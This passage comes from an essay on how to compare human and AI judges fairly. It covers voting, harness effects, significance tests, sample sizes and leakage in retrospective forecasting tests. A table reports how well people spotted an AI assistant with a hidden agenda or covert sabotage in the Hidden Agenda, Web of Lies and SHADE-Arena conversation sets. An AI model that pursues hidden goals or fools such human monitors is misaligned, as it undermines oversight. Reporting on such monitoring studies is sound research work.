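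How the bonus is calculated matters too. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) paid an extra $2 to the best quarter of participants and $1 to the next quarter, ranked by a score that weighted speed and errors equally. That suits a study about time, but in the virology test it would reward people for rushing. A bonus based on the Brier score would be better because it rewards honest probabilities as well as correct answers.

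Test-makers also use attention checks, simple questions that anyone reading properly will get right. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) excluded 20 people who had failed more than one of five such checks or had averaged under a second per answer, leaving 162. Removing careless people raises the human baseline, which is fair if the test-maker sets the rule beforehand, as when excluding people who know too much. The model needs a matching rule that allows a run to be repeated if a technical fault lost the reply, but not because the answer was wrong.

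Some participants recruited online may now be AI agents, and including their answers would mix model output into the human baseline. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* collected its answers in January 2025 and notes that AI agents have since made online data harder to collect. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) put a button on each page that people couldn't see but automated browsers could detect. The researchers replaced ten participants after checking the records by hand.

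### The form of the answer

Restricting the possible answers can change what people appear to think. Firestone describes image-recognition programs that labelled meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Few people would describe the patterns that way, but people who had to choose from labels available to the programs agreed with them more often than chance would predict.

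In the virology test, both judges can choose A or B and state a probability. To keep the test fair, the model should be allowed to reason before it answers, and the teacher shouldn't have to type computer-readable code. The test-maker should also shuffle the answers. In Xu and colleagues' version of GPQA Diamond, the correct answer was always Option 1. They doubt that this affected the results much, but any judge that tended to pick the first option would have scored higher because of it.

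### One person, a majority or the best performer

"The human score" can mean the average individual score, the score of a group's majority answers, or the best performer's score. Xu and colleagues found that individual answers were right 43.5% of the time and majority answers 49.9%. GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, so it led the average individual by about 25 points and a small group by 19. The first two human scores estimate how accurate an answer someone can expect from asking one layperson or several. The best performer's score shows what is possible, but the test-maker must choose that person using other questions, because a top score is partly luck.

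ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. For each level of each game, its baseline was the median number of moves among those who completed the level. The baseline leaves out people who didn't finish, so it describes successful players rather than the typical person.

Majorities often do better than individuals because one person's mistake can be outvoted. If five independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

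10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

The 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways in which exactly three and exactly four of the five can be right. The group is right 68% of the time without anyone's judgement improving. The Condorcet jury theorem generalises this result. If independent voters are each right more than half the time on two-way questions, the accuracy of their majority approaches 100% as the group grows. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five does worse, at 32%.

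Majority voting helps less when judges make the same errors. Suppose that on half of the virology pairs, all five judges respond to the same clue, such as a confident tone, and give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. On the other half, they judge independently, and their majority is right 68.3% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 68.3% ≈ 64% of the time, so voting improves accuracy half as much as it would if they judged every pair independently.

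Something similar happened when Xu and colleagues' participants read conversations and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The calculated column below shows what a majority of three independent people would have scored.

| Set of conversations | One person | Three independent people (calculated) | Actual majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 77.8% | 87.4% | 83.3% |
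| Web of Lies | 73.3% | 82.4% | 73.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | 43.8% | 40.7% | 42.2% |

On Web of Lies, the majority vote did no better than individuals, probably because some conversations fooled most of their readers. On SHADE-Arena, individuals did worse than chance, and the majority vote did slightly worse than individuals. Each set has only about 60 conversations, so small differences may be luck.

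Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures the effect with a standard formula:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. Nine models from seven developers classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. With r at 0.391, the formula gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, while the prediction for independent judges of the same quality was 94%. The best single model reached 71.8%, and it beat the panel on two other sets of questions. Kohli's answer key is the majority view of 100 people, so the models' shared "errors" are cases where they disagreed with that majority together.

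### Asking one model many times

GPT-5-mini's 68.9% also came from a vote. Xu and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question and took the most common one. This differs from polling 20 people, because the answers all come from one model and share its biases.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on average, with 90% of its answers right on half of the pairs and only 30% right on the other half. With five answers per pair, the majority vote is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, or 58% overall. With 20 answers per pair, overall accuracy falls to about 52%. Voting removes random slips, but it also makes the model's habitual mistakes almost certain. It would have improved accuracy if the model had been right more often than wrong on most pairs.

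Even separately trained copies of a model tend to make errors on the same items. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Errors in repeated answers from a single copy are probably even more correlated.

The test-maker should compare a typical single answer from the model with the average individual's answer, and compare a group of people with a panel of different models. A vote among one model's answers has no close human equivalent, since a person asked the same question 20 times remembers the earlier replies. Such a vote is still a legitimate way to use a model, but the test-maker should report the single-answer score beside it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for a justification whenever the human figure is neither an average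 nor the same measure as the model's.

### Identical conditions or each judge at its best

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much test conditions can change a score. A *harness* is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every developer's model and let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% in another harness, which used two features OpenAI had designed for its models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and compress long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported gains from the same two features with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

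Comparing two models is misleading if they used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had published that comparison itself. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness.

The standard harness treats all models alike, but it doesn't necessarily treat models and people alike. A person playing the game keeps their train of thought between moves, so the harness with the higher score is closer to human conditions in this respect. Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, or people machine limits, where possible. Otherwise, he recommends fitting the task to each of them, as psychologists do when they reward children with stickers and adults with money.

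A researcher who wants to know whether the person or the model makes better use of the same material should give both the same proposals, instructions and tools. A funder deciding which to consult should instead let each work at its best, giving the model a well-tested prompt and the person time, pay and a search engine. Neither arrangement matches casual use, where someone who types a single line into a chatbot or asks a neighbour in passing may get a worse answer than the best-case scores suggest.

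A test that lets each judge work at its best is harder to make fair, because the test-maker can keep improving one side until it wins. Setting a budget for each side beforehand helps, as does trying out the prompt and the human instructions on separate pairs. Getting results under both standards requires a second group of people, as the control run does.

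## How many questions and how many people

The model's lead of 28 correct picks to 24 in the virology test could reflect better judgement or just the 40 pairs the test-maker happened to choose. The test-maker can calculate how likely chance alone would be to produce such a lead. A related calculation, best done before collecting any answers, gives the number of pairs the test needs.

### Counting the disagreements

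The teacher and the model answered the same 40 pairs, so this is a *paired design*, and the test-maker can compare them pair by pair:

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 19 | 9 |
| Model wrong | 5 | 7 |

The 26 pairs on which both were right or both were wrong add the same amount to each score. The model's whole lead comes from the other 14, which it won by nine to five. *McNemar's test*, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only those 14. If the two judges were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of nine or more heads in 14 tosses is

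(2002 + 1001 + 364 + 91 + 14 + 1) ÷ 16,384 = 0.21

where the numbers in brackets count the ways of getting exactly nine heads, exactly ten, and so on up to 14. An equally uneven result in the teacher's favour would have been just as surprising, so the test-maker doubles this to 0.42. That is the *p-value*, the probability of a split at least this uneven between two equally good judges. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. To get there with 14 disagreements, the model would have had to win 12 of them.

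A lead of four questions cannot be significant on this test. Even the most favourable split, four to nil, gives a p-value of 0.125, the same as four heads in four tosses. Five to nil gives 0.06 and six to nil gives 0.03, so a judge needs a lead of at least six questions, and usually more, however many questions are asked.

Pairing also makes the estimate of the gap more precise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question whenever two models answer the same ones, because both tend to do worse on the same questions and subtracting their scores cancels out that shared difficulty. In the virology test, the paired calculation puts the model's lead at 10 points, with a 95% margin of 18 points either way. Treating the two totals as separate samples would widen the margin to 21 points.

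### How many questions to ask

Suppose the model's true accuracy on questions of this kind is 70% and the person's is 60%. The test-maker wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. For right-or-wrong answers, Miller's sample-size formula comes to roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × s ÷ g²

Here n is the number of questions, g is the true gap in accuracy, and s is the share of questions that exactly one judge gets right. The 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², where 1.960 comes from the 5% and 0.842 from the 80%.

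If the judges' errors are independent, only the model is right on 0.7 × 0.4 = 28% of questions and only the person is right on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. So s, the share of questions that exactly one of them gets right, is 46%, and the test needs 7.85 × 0.46 ÷ 0.01, or about 360 questions. If the two judges tend to fail on the same questions, only the model might be right on 16% and only the person on 6%. The gap is still ten points, but s falls to 22% and about 170 questions are enough.

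The teacher and the model disagreed on 14 of 40 pairs, or 35%. At that rate, the test-maker would need about 275 pairs to detect a ten-point gap reliably. With 40 pairs, the chance of detecting it is below one in five, and only a gap of about 26 points would be easy to detect. Small tests also exaggerate the gaps they detect. With 14 disagreements, the narrowest significant result is 12 to two, a lead of 25 points. If the true gap is ten points, any significant result will therefore show a gap at least two and a half times as large.

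Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many questions. In Miller's example, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. Many evaluations are much smaller. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such analyses, cites a 2020 finding that many standard test sets in language research are too small to detect the differences that papers claim.

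When new questions are scarce, asking the model each question several times and averaging its scores removes some of the luck in individual answers. Miller calculates that, on a test of 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, taking ten answers per question instead of one from each of two models would reduce the smallest detectable gap between them from 13.2 to 7.5 points. If only the model repeats its answers, as in a test against a person, Miller's formula gives about 11 points. To reduce the luck in the human scores, the test-maker has to recruit more people.

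### Questions and people are both samples

A funder reading about the test wants a result that holds for plant virology in general and for people like the teacher. The 40 pairs and the teacher are only samples, and a different draw of either could have changed the result. McNemar's test accounts for chance in the choice of pairs but not in the choice of person, so its result applies only to this teacher.

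Psychologists have long made the opposite mistake, allowing for variation between people but ignoring variation between questions. Clark warned in 1973 that language researchers treated the words in their experiments as if no others could have been chosen. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that researchers still seldom took the sampling of materials into account. In simulations reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that, in extreme cases, two common tests produced false alarms at least ten times as often as intended. Wolsiefer notes that when an analysis ignores variation between materials, its result still generalises to new people, but only if they receive exactly the same materials.

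Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, set out how both kinds of variation add up. Adapted to a group of people and one model who all answer the same questions, their approach gives

variance of the measured gap = σ²(questions) ÷ q + σ²(people) ÷ p + σ²(residual) ÷ (p × q)

with q questions and p people. Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average:

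- σ(questions) measures how much the gap between people and model changes from one question to the next. If 60% of people get a question right and the model also gets it right, the gap on that question is −0.4. If the model gets it wrong, the gap is +0.6.
- σ(people) measures how much people differ in overall accuracy.
- σ(residual) covers everything else, such as one person's lucky guess on one question.

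The AI model has no term because it is the only model of interest. A test-maker who wants to generalise to other models needs to test several and add a term for the model.

Suppose there are 20 questions and σ(questions) is 0.4. With an unlimited number of people, the second and third terms vanish, but the standard error is still 0.4 ÷ √20 = 0.089. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or 17.5 points, so the test could not distinguish a ten-point lead from no lead. The table shows the margin in percentage points if σ(people) is 0.1 and σ(residual) is 0.45, which are plausible values for yes/no answers.

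| People | 20 questions | 80 questions | 320 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 24 | 21 |
| 5 | 21 | 13 | 10 |
| 20 | 19 | 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| No limit | 17.5 | 9 | 4 |

Similarly, in the top row, where there is only one person, the margin stays above 19 points even with thousands of questions, because nobody can tell whether this teacher is typical. In practice the problem is worse, because the test-maker can't measure σ(people) from one person and has to borrow a value from another study.

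Many experiments use too few questions. Judd and colleagues mention a review of one research field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge. If people and questions vary about equally, they advise adding to whichever sample is smaller.

They also describe a design that suits tiring tasks, in which different groups of people answer different questions. If 20 people all judge the same 20 pairs, they give 400 answers and the margin is 19 points. If they form four groups of five, and each group judges its own 20 pairs, they still give 400 answers but cover 80 pairs, and the margin falls to 11 points. The model has to answer all 80 pairs, which takes little effort. The test-maker should assign people to groups at random, so that one group isn't more able than the others.

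The same reasoning applies to repeating someone else's test. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that researchers should use new people and new materials, and often more materials than the original test used, because the original result might depend on quirks of the original materials.

### Questions that share a source

All these calculations assume that the questions are drawn independently from the field. This assumption fails if the 40 virology pairs come from ten laboratories, four from each. A laboratory with unreliable equipment may produce four surprising failures, and a judge who misjudges one of them will probably misjudge the others.

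The *design effect* measures the cost of such grouping:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same source, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. In a comparison of two judges, the results in question are the differences between their scores. With four pairs per laboratory and ρ at 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so the 40 pairs are worth about 40 ÷ 1.9 = 21 unrelated pairs.

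In practice, ρ varies widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, compared ways of choosing 100 problems from a set of school mathematics questions in which each template has many variants. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Templates accounted for roughly three quarters of the variation. In a set of programming tasks, the software project a task came from accounted for under 4%, but 40 tasks from two projects were still only as informative as about 26 tasks chosen at random.

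Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for the variation that questions in the same group share. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustered standard errors were three times as large as ordinary ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

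These corrections work poorly with few sources. Qiu also tried resampling whole templates, which has much the same purpose as Miller's method. With ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Intervals that were widened using a value of ρ from separate pilot data contained it 93 to 98% of the time for the grouped draws. The virology test-maker will rarely have pilot data, so the practical advice is to take one pair from each of 40 laboratories if possible, and to report the number of laboratories as well as the number of pairs.

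### Intervals for small tests

The usual margin on a score is 1.96 standard errors on either side. For the model's 28 out of 40, that gives 56% to 84%. The method relies on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable with few questions. A model that gets 20 out of 20 right has an estimated standard error of zero, so its interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the model can't make mistakes.

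Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the *Wilson interval*, which is

(a + z²/2n ± z × √(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

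with a for the measured accuracy, n for the number of questions and z = 1.96. The formula pulls the estimate slightly towards 50%, and more strongly when n is small. It gives the model 55% to 82% and the teacher 45% to 74%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 84% to 100%.

Miller, who has large evaluations in mind, recommends the bell-curve method that Bowyer and colleagues reject. The two approaches agree once there are many hundreds of questions, but tests with human judges are seldom that large. Even with the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, the model's 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

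Two overlapping intervals don't show that the judges are equally good. If the model got 28 pairs right and the teacher 20, and the model was right on every pair the teacher got right, the intervals would overlap (55% to 82% and 35% to 65%). But the model would have been right in all eight disagreements, which gives a p-value of 0.008. McNemar's test in its coin-toss form is also safe with small numbers, because it calculates the probability exactly instead of approximating it with a bell curve.

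### A real case with 45 questions

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, ran a test very similar to the virology example. Judges read descriptions of two ideas for AI research, such as two ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules, and predicted which had performed better on most of a set of benchmarks. The correct answers came from published papers. The AI judge was a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on 6,000 earlier pairs, combined with a program that looked up related papers.

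The humans were 25 expert researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, and 68% had published on their assigned topic. Each of the five topics had five judges, who spent nine minutes per pair on average. The results below cover 45 pairs, 6 to 12 per topic, with Wilson intervals calculated from the totals.

| Judge | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
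| AI system | 29 | 64.4% | 50% to 77% |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 | 60.0% | 45% to 73% |
| Majority of five researchers | 22 | 48.9% | 35% to 63% |

Wen and colleagues write that their system beat the experts "by a large margin". It led the majority by 29 pairs to 22, or 15.6 points. But the p-value depends on how many pairs only the system got right and how many only the majority got right, which can't be worked out from those totals.

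| System alone right | Majority alone right | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.07 |
| 15 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 23 | 16 | 0.34 |

The first and last rows are the most and least favourable splits that the totals allow. The 15 to 8 split is roughly what independent errors would produce. The lead is significant only if the majority got at most one pair right that the system got wrong, which is unlikely for judges this different. A table listing each judge's verdict on each pair would show whether the lead is significant, and would take up less than a page.

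A test would need about 160 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size between judges with independent errors. If five experts each spent nine minutes on every pair, that would take around 120 hours of expert time, which helps explain why human baselines are so often small. Laypeople would cost less per hour, but the test would still need about as many pairs.

The system was also scored more strictly than the researchers. Wen and colleagues showed it each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked it correct only if it chose the right idea both times. Random guessing would score 25% under that rule. The system's 64.4% may therefore understate how well it would do if scored as the researchers were.

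### Picking the best person afterwards

Wen and colleagues describe the 60% for the best researchers as a ceiling, and acknowledge that they chose the best researcher on each topic using the same pairs that produced the score. With so few pairs, this choice can raise the score a lot. If all five researchers on a topic with nine pairs guessed, each would get 50% on average, but the highest score of the five would average 69%. The actual 60% is lower, perhaps because the researchers made many of the same mistakes, and it gives no evidence that any of them could do better than chance.

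This selection favours the humans, so it can't explain the system's lead of two pairs over the best researchers. But that lead is far too small to rule out chance. Even the most favourable split, two to nil, has a p-value of 0.5.

Choosing people, models or prompts on one half of the questions and scoring them on the other half removes the effect of selection. That effect shrinks as the test grows. Picking the best of ten equally poor prompts could add about 25 percentage points by luck on a test of nine pairs, but would add about two on a test of 1,585.

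### The larger tests of the same system

Wen and colleagues ran their system on 1,585 pairs, and it was right on 77% of them, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The extra training made most of the difference, since GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% without it. The true margin is probably wider, because the researchers paired ideas from the same paper, and several pairs may come from one paper.

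No people judged those 1,585 pairs. The experts' 48.9% should be compared with the system's 64.4% on the same 45 pairs, not with its 77% on the full set. The paper's introduction calls the 45 pairs challenging, so the experts might also have done better on the full set.

The remaining test used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which no model could have read about. The system got 21 of them right (63.6%). The interval runs from 47% to 78%, so this result alone doesn't rule out guessing. The larger test is much more precise, but it can't rule out leakage as firmly.

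### Deciding when to stop, and writing it down

Suppose the virology test-maker checks the p-value after every tenth pair, planning to stop once it falls below 0.05. Each check is another chance to get a significant result by luck. In a large test, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 14% with five evenly spaced checks, and to about 19% with ten. The simplest *stopping rule* is to fix the number of questions and people beforehand and analyse the answers once. If the test-maker has good reason to stop early, they can plan five checks and stop only if the p-value is below 0.01, which keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%.

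Choosing among analyses has the same effect. A test-maker who compares the judges separately on five unrelated kinds of experiment, and reports whichever comparison is significant, has a 23% chance of finding a difference between two equally good judges. *Preregistration* guards against this. The test-maker writes the plan and deposits it, before collecting answers, on a public site that records the date. For the virology test, the plan would include:

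- the number of pairs, where they come from, and how many share a laboratory;
- how the test-maker will recruit people, and the rule for excluding any of them;
- the model's exact version, prompt and tools;
- whether the human score is an average, a majority or one person chosen on other questions;
- the main comparison and the smallest gap that would matter in practice;
- the stopping rule, and what happens to missing or unclear answers.

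The test-maker can still explore the data in other ways, as long as they report those findings separately from the planned comparison. Preregistration doesn't fix a bad plan or make 40 pairs more informative.

The planned analysis in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also compares two sets of answers from the same model, where there is no real difference to find. If an analysis regularly finds one anyway, it is flawed. The same check would suit human–AI tests.

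### What a small test can still show

Forty pairs are enough to reveal a very large gap. If the model is right 90% of the time and the person 60%, and their errors are independent, the formula above gives 37 pairs. For some practical questions, only a gap that large would matter. For example, a funder might not replace a trusted adviser to gain five percentage points of accuracy.

A small test can also rule things out. In the virology example, the 95% interval for the model's lead runs from about −8 to +28 points, so the teacher is unlikely to be more than eight points better than the model on pairs like these. Establishing that the two are equal would require an equivalence test with its margin chosen beforehand. In Wen and colleagues' test, the results on 45 pairs likewise make it unlikely that a majority vote of experts would be right more than about 63% of the time on such pairs. This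 finding is more secure than the system's lead and may be more useful to a funder who relies on expert panels. It also suggests that untrained judges would not do much worse than experts on this task, though nobody tested any.

A small test is most dependable as a pilot for a larger one. Forty pairs give a first estimate of how often the judges disagree, which is the input to the sample-size formula that test-makers are least able to guess. A pilot with several people also shows how much they vary. Seven teams could each run 40 new pairs under the same plan and publish every verdict, whether or not their own result was significant. Together they would have 280 pairs, enough to detect a ten-point gap at the rate of disagreement seen here.

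## When the outcome becomes known

The quickest way to get 280 pairs is to use experiments that have already finished. Their results are in journals, so the test-maker can score both judges on the day they answer. A test of this kind is a *retrospective test*, which forecasting researchers also call *backtesting*. In a *prospective test*, both judges answer while the plants are still growing, and the test-maker can't score them until the laboratories report.

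| Stage | Retrospective test | Prospective test |
|---|---|---|
| The test-maker writes the questions | Results already exist. The choice of questions or their wording may give answers away. | No results exist yet. Some experiments may run late or never finish. |
| The judges commit to their answers | Either judge may remember a result or find it online. | A judge may find early results, or answer later than the other and see more news. |
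| The outcomes arrive | They are already there, so scoring is immediate. | They take months or years. By then the model may be out of date, and one event may have settled many questions. |

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls the prospective design ideal but too slow for comparing new models as they appear. Researchers therefore usually limit the model to information from before some past date and ask it about events between then and now. This works only if no later information reaches the model. *Leakage* is any route by which a judge gets the answer, or a strong hint of it, from information it should not have.

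### How answers leak into a retrospective test

The most obvious way for a model to learn the outcome is through its training. Developers publish a *knowledge cutoff*, the date at which a model's training text supposedly ends, to warn users that answers may be out of date. They don't promise that nothing later got in. Sometimes the date applies only to the main body of text, and feedback collected from users afterwards adds a little later information. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff when President Biden had met President Xi that year. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that the model may have guessed, because the press had discussed a possible visit in October.

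The model's release date is a safer boundary, because developers very rarely retrain a version they have already released. If the model in the virology test came out on 1 June, its training can't include a result that first became public in July. The test-maker has to check when the result became public, since a laboratory may have presented it at a conference months before the journal article. Developers can also add news to the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the instructions for a Claude model with a cutoff of November 2024 included the name of the US president inaugurated in January 2025.

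A test-maker can also reveal answers by choosing only questions that have already been settled. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could be sure of a no. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was a fair question in 2021, but in a test held in 2025, a judge who knew nothing about her health could work out that the answer was no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set had been settled early in this way, and at least 10% in another were trivial for the same reason.

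A test-maker in virology could make this mistake with an experiment begun in 2024 on whether a plant's resistance to a virus lasts five years. In 2026 the test-maker could know the result only if the resistance had already failed. The remedy is to use a question only if the test-maker could have confirmed every possible answer by the day of the test.

Questions written from news reports can hint at their own answers, because news mostly covers things that happened, often in odd detail. One set that Paleka and colleagues examined included a question about whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple programs answered over 80% of the yes/no questions in that set correctly by picking up such patterns. In the virology test, one proposal in every pair fails, so a judge can't score well by always predicting success.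 But a test-maker who describes the experiments after reading the results may unintentionally make the successful ones sound better. It is safer to use the proposals as the laboratories wrote them before starting work.

Many test questions come from public forecasting websites, where the model may also find the predictions people made at the time. A model that copies those predictions will match the human baseline without showing any judgement of its own.

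### What date-filtered search lets through

Forecasters usually do research before they answer, so many retrospective tests let the model search the web with a filter that should exclude everything after a chosen date. Paleka and colleagues found pages with wrong dates, and old pages with newer comments or sidebars. They also found that later events can affect which old pages a search engine returns, which even a perfect date filter would not prevent. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, prominently featured US politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until January 2021.

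In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often such leaks occur. They searched Google for each of 393 settled questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with the filter set to the day the question opened. This produced 38,879 pages. A language model rated how much each page revealed, from 0 (nothing useful) to 4 (the answer itself). On a sample of 134 pages, it gave the same rating as human raters 76% of the time, and most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings.

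For 71% of questions, at least one page gave a major hint (a rating of 3 or 4), and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. Only 1.2% of all pages revealed an answer, but a search that collects about 100 pages per question has many chances to find one. A test-maker who checks a few pages by hand could easily conclude that the filter works.

Some of these pages had gained content since they were first published. For a question asked in 2021 about North Korean missile launches, the search returned a database first published in 2017 that had since added launches up to 2023. In another case, a 2016 article contained no later information, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. A page marked as last updated in 2020 included Finland's 2023 entry into NATO. Omissions can also reveal an outcome. A timeline of relations between the US and Iran up to 2025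 listed no war, which all but answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

El Lahib and colleagues tested how much this matters by having the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 yes/no questions from 2025 using different groups of pages.

| Pages the model received | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Clean pages only | 0.242 |
| Pages with major hints or the answer | 0.108 |
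| Pages with the answer only | 0.129 |

The paper's abstract reports a score of 0.242 without leaks and 0.108 with them. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so the model had almost no skill on these questions without leaks, but looked like a very good forecaster with them. The gap would be smaller in an ordinary test, because the researchers used only questions for which some page gave the answer away. If leaks improved the score by this much on 41% of questions and had no effect on the rest, the average would be about 0.19. In a real search, the model would also receive clean pages, which might dilute the effect. Even so, a score of 0.19 would make a model with no skill look useful.

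Removing pages that mention later events doesn't fully fix the test. Paleka and colleagues point out that an author may later correct an article that originally predicted the wrong outcome. If the filter discards the corrected version, the model doesn't get the misleading evidence that a forecaster would have had at the time, so its score is too good. El Lahib and colleagues recommend saving copies of web pages before the outcomes are known and searching only those copies.

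Saved pages solve the problem for models but not for people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains that developers can wipe a bot's memory and rerun it on old questions with a snapshot of past data. Nobody can do this with a person who followed last year's election, so a retrospective test with human judges needs outcomes that few people heard about, such as the results of plant virus experiments. The model is much more likely than the teacher to have come across those results.

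### BrainBench

The best-known retrospective test of this kind is BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024). They took short summaries of published neuroscience studies and made a second version of each, changing only the result. Judges had to pick the version with the true result. Models averaged 81% and neuroscientists 63%. The neuroscientists were specialists, so the test doesn't directly estimate how a schoolteacher would do.

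The neuroscientists read both versions and chose one. For each model, the researchers calculated which version was less surprising, based on the probabilities the model assigned to the words. A chatbot's users never see these probabilities.

Since the studies were already in print, Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised them. A model predicts memorised text much better than its wording would suggest, so they compared how well the model predicted each passage with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. They found no sign of memorisation. The models also did no better on studies published earlier in the year, which were more likely to have been in their training text.

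These checks make word-for-word memory an unlikely explanation, but they are less able to rule out that a model had read about the finding elsewhere, such as in a conference abstract or an earlier paper from the same laboratory. The altered versions may also have read slightly less naturally than the originals, which would help a judge that works by noticing surprising words. The models tested are now several generations old, so BrainBench is mainly useful as a design. A similar test today would need summaries of studies that finished after the model's release, and ideally someone who didn't know which result was true would write both versions.

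### Laypeople predicting replications

Replications make good questions for non-specialists. A replication repeats an earlier study to see whether it gives the same result, so the judge can read a plain description of the original study, and the outcome is usually a clear yes or no.

Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology about 27 well-known findings. When they read only a description of each study, 59% of their predictions were right, and 67% were right when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. Someone who can't assess the statistics can therefore still use a plain statement of how strong the evidence is.

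Marcoci and colleagues compared less and more experienced judges in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025). Groups discussed 100 claims from papers not yet peer reviewed, and the researchers ran replications of 29. After the discussions, beginners classified 69% of those 29 claims correctly and experienced participants 61%. The difference is about two claims, far too few to show that beginners are better, and the study found no significant difference in accuracy. The beginners weren't a random sample of the public.

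To compare a current model fairly with people, a test-maker would need replications that are still under way and new people to predict their results. The replication results for the original claims are now public, and the model's training data may include them.

### A prospective test with 30 businesses

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, did something similar with businesses. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for proposed products. All 30 had launched after the training cutoffs of the models tested. The judges had to predict which projects would raise the most money.

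Every judge read the same summaries of about 500 words, which left out each project's name and how much it had raised so far. They all answered within the same 72 hours, from 31 October to 2 November 2025. The researchers then deposited the predictions in Zenodo, a public research archive, before the fundraising ended.

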